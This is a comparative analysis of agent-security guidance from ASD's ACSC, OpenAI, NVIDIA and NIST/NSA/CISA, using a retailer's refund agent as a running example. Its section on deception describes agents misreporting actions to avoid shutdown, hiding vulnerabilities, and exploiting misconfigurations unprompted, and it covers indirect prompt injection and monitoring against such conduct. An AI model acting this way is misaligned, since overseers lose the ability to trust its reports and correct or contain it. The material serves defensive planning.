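The table compares the documents that give the most direct advice on running agents. It leaves out OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy, which are more useful for identifying risks, and NIST's identity principles, which cover only one kind of control.

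| Question | ASD's ACSC and partners | OpenAI | NVIDIA | NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats assumed | Attackers, mistakes, deception by agents, failures that spread | Malicious content, stolen or excessive authority, mistaken or misaligned agents | Mainly indirect prompt injection | Agents that break their limits without instruction |
| Detail of sandbox rules | Brief: isolate agents and separate risky ones | General: limit files, network and processes | Exact: files to protect, connections to block, types of virtualisation | Some: single-use infrastructure, strict allowlists, a monitored gateway |
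| Trust in input filters | They "can partially mitigate" common risks | Low: treats everything the agent reads as untrusted | None of the nine controls relies on them | Injection is outside the main definition |
| Who approves | A person for high-impact actions; several agents for moderate ones | A policy or person independent of the agent | The user, every time; nobody can approve some actions | Leaders decide whether to start or resume a run |
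| Autonomy accepted | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with autonomy growing in stages | Growing, with a review before each expansion | Free action inside the workspace | Long tasks with limited supervision |
| Evidence offered | Five invented scenarios | Invented cases | The red team's experience | Established incident practice and tests of frontier models |

The evidence for the last column comes from ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

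### How much autonomy to accept

The frameworks differ most on which tasks an agent should do at all. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent would probably not qualify, because it moves money and reads customers' private emails. OpenAI would allow such an agent if its limits, approvals and monitoring were adequate.

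The agencies' limit is less absolute than it sounds. In the same document, ASD's ACSC recommends that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never attempted any. It also recommends increasing access and autonomy in stages. It concludes that companies should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature. The guidance probably means that a company should start with low-risk work and go further only when it has good evidence.

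OpenAI's checklist gives more help with that next step. Before an agent gains more reach, the company should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. The company should also confirm that someone has approved the new authority and that monitoring and recovery will still work.

Suppose the retailer wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $100 without approval, instead of $50. In its drill, 33 minutes passed before the broker refused every old token. If an attacker took the maximum at a steady rate for that long, the loss would be:

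**$100 per refund × 40 refunds an hour × 33/60 of an hour = $2,200**

That is twice the loss under the old limit, and an attacker who used the whole hour's allowance at once could take $4,000. The retailer can compare those figures with the staff time it would save. But OpenAI doesn't say how much loss is too much, and the agencies don't define "low-risk". A team eager to launch could complete OpenAI's checklist for almost any agent, or call almost any task low-risk. The retailer should therefore decide the largest loss it will accept before anyone asks for more autonomy.

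OpenAI and the agencies also have different incentives. OpenAI earns more when its customers give agents more work, so it may underrate the risks. A security agency may face criticism after a breach but gains little when a company saves labour. It may therefore underrate the drawbacks of leaving work to employees, who also make mistakes and fall for fraud.

### Attackers, mistakes and deception

The agencies count deception by the agent as a risk. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid a shutdown, or hide a vulnerability instead of reporting it. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends using several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs, and setting alarms for actions that don't match its stated intentions. OpenAI accounts for misaligned agents and for tampering with controls and records, but doesn't discuss deception itself.

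The agencies give no figures for how often agents deceive anyone. A company doesn't need those figures before following their advice, because an outsider can also make an agent give a false report, as attackers did in the Gray Swan competition.

NVIDIA concentrates on indirect prompt injection and leaves out inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. This is reasonable when a developer reads the code an agent writes before using it, but nobody checks most of the refund agent's output before the payment system pays. An improper refund breaks no rule about files or network connections, so the retailer could apply all nine of NVIDIA's controls and still lose the money.

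In the October incident practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA address a different threat. They expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" even when nobody asks them to. That expectation makes sense for AI laboratories after the containment failures of 2026, but it may be too pessimistic for an ordinary business agent, since the best-documented cases came from hacking tests and training. The agencies' network advice is still close to NVIDIA's, because a strict allowlist works against both threats.

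### Exact rules and broad ones

ASD's ACSC recommends isolation and segmentation to limit the effects of a failure, and sandboxes for testing agents before production. An ordinary container with an open network connection might satisfy that wording. NVIDIA's rules are much harder to satisfy by accident, and a tester can check them by trying to change a protected file or contact an unapproved server and seeing whether the attempt fails.

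OpenAI is more specific than the agencies but less specific than NVIDIA. OpenAI says that files, network connections and processes need limits, but lets the enterprise choose the technology.

Exact rules also have disadvantages. NVIDIA wrote its rules mainly for coding agents, so companies have to adapt them for other work, as the retailer did for an agent that runs with no user present. The details may also go out of date, and NVIDIA advises revisiting its principles as agentic tools gain new features. The agencies' broader wording applies equally to procurement and coding agents. A company can use the agencies' headings to check that it has covered each subject, then write its own rules in as much detail as NVIDIA's.

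### Filters and approvals

None of these documents relies on filters to stop prompt injection. ASD's ACSC recommends them as one layer among several. OpenAI's guide concentrates on limiting what the agent can do after it has read something harmful, and all of NVIDIA's controls work similarly. NIST's identity principles state that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and an earlier NIST post says that, on their own, guardrails in the model are "not yet fully equipped" for the security problems of agents. This caution fits the tests in which adaptive attacks beat most published defences.

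The sources differ more on who should approve an exception. NVIDIA leaves the decision to the user, normally the developer waiting for the agent to finish, who understands the project but also has a reason to say yes. OpenAI wants an independent decision before actions such as sending funds or changing records. Each approach suits its source's subject. OpenAI's rule is better for payments because an employee who wrongly approves a refund spends the company's money, while a developer who wrongly approves a network connection may expose their own laptop.

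Of these sources, only the agencies recommend that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes. A company that adopts the idea should give the approving agents the order record instead of the customer's email, so that one malicious email can't mislead them all.

### The evidence behind the advice

ASD's ACSC illustrates each of its five risk groups with an invented scenario. OpenAI also uses invented cases, such as its invoice agent. NVIDIA relies on its red team's experience. It says its mandatory controls together block simple attacks that have occurred in practice, but doesn't say how many attacks it examined or what share the controls blocked. None of the three measures how much its recommendations reduce harm.

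The advice can still be sound. If a sandbox has no network connection, a script inside it can't upload a file, and a company can confirm this with a simple test. Measurements matter more for controls that depend on the judgement of people or models, such as approval by several agents. Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code. These are a vendor's figures for one product, but they give a buyer something definite to check.

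Better measurements may take a while. The agencies say that current evaluation methods can leave gaps that make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. That is a good reason for their cautious limit on tasks, but it also means they can't show that following their advice would make a riskier task safe enough.

Agreement among the frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI cites NIST, OWASP and Google's Secure AI Framework. ASD's ACSC refers readers to NIST and OWASP, and OWASP maps its list for language models to NIST's work. The NSA and CISA helped write both the Five Eyes guidance and the October incident practices. If all these documents recommend least privilege, their recommendations are not all independent findings.

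Commercial interests may also affect what the frameworks emphasise. OpenAI sells agents, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so both benefit when more companies use agents. OWASP named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors when it announced its 2026 documents. OpenAI's warning that strict controls can push people towards less supervised tools is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants its product to be easy to adopt.

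A buyer can ask whether advice requires its author's products. NVIDIA's nine controls don't require any NVIDIA product, which is a modest reason to trust them. OpenAI's principles would also work with another company's agents.

### Which framework to use for which job

Most companies will need more than one of these documents, and each leaves something for the company to add.

| Job | Start with | What the company must add |
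|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a task suits an agent | ASD's ACSC | Its own definition of low-risk, including a largest acceptable loss |
| Decide whether an agent may do more | OpenAI's checklist | Pass marks, set in advance |
| Configure a sandbox for a coding agent | NVIDIA | Limits on harmful uses of permitted tools |
| Look for missing threats | OWASP's two lists and NIST's draft taxonomy | Risks specific to its business, such as false refund claims |
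| Design identities and credentials | NIST's identity principles | Technical details, until NIST publishes its practice guide |
| Prepare for an agent that exceeds its authority | The October incident practices | A plan for prompt injection and stolen credentials |
| Include agents in an existing compliance programme | The SP 800-53 catalogue | Its own adaptations for agents, until NIST publishes the overlays |

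A software company whose developers use coding agents should read NVIDIA's guidance first, because it can apply the three mandatory controls straight away. The retailer should start with OpenAI's guide, since its agent's most serious actions are business transactions. It should then use the Five Eyes guidance to challenge its conclusions. If the retailer can't explain why paying refunds is low-risk with all its limits in place, it should give the agent less to do.

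For the refund scripts, the retailer can adopt NVIDIA's file and network rules in the stricter form it has already written. It can tell the auditor which document it used for each decision and where it departed from the advice. It should also hand over the results of its nightly boundary tests, because a company can follow any of these frameworks and still get a setting wrong.
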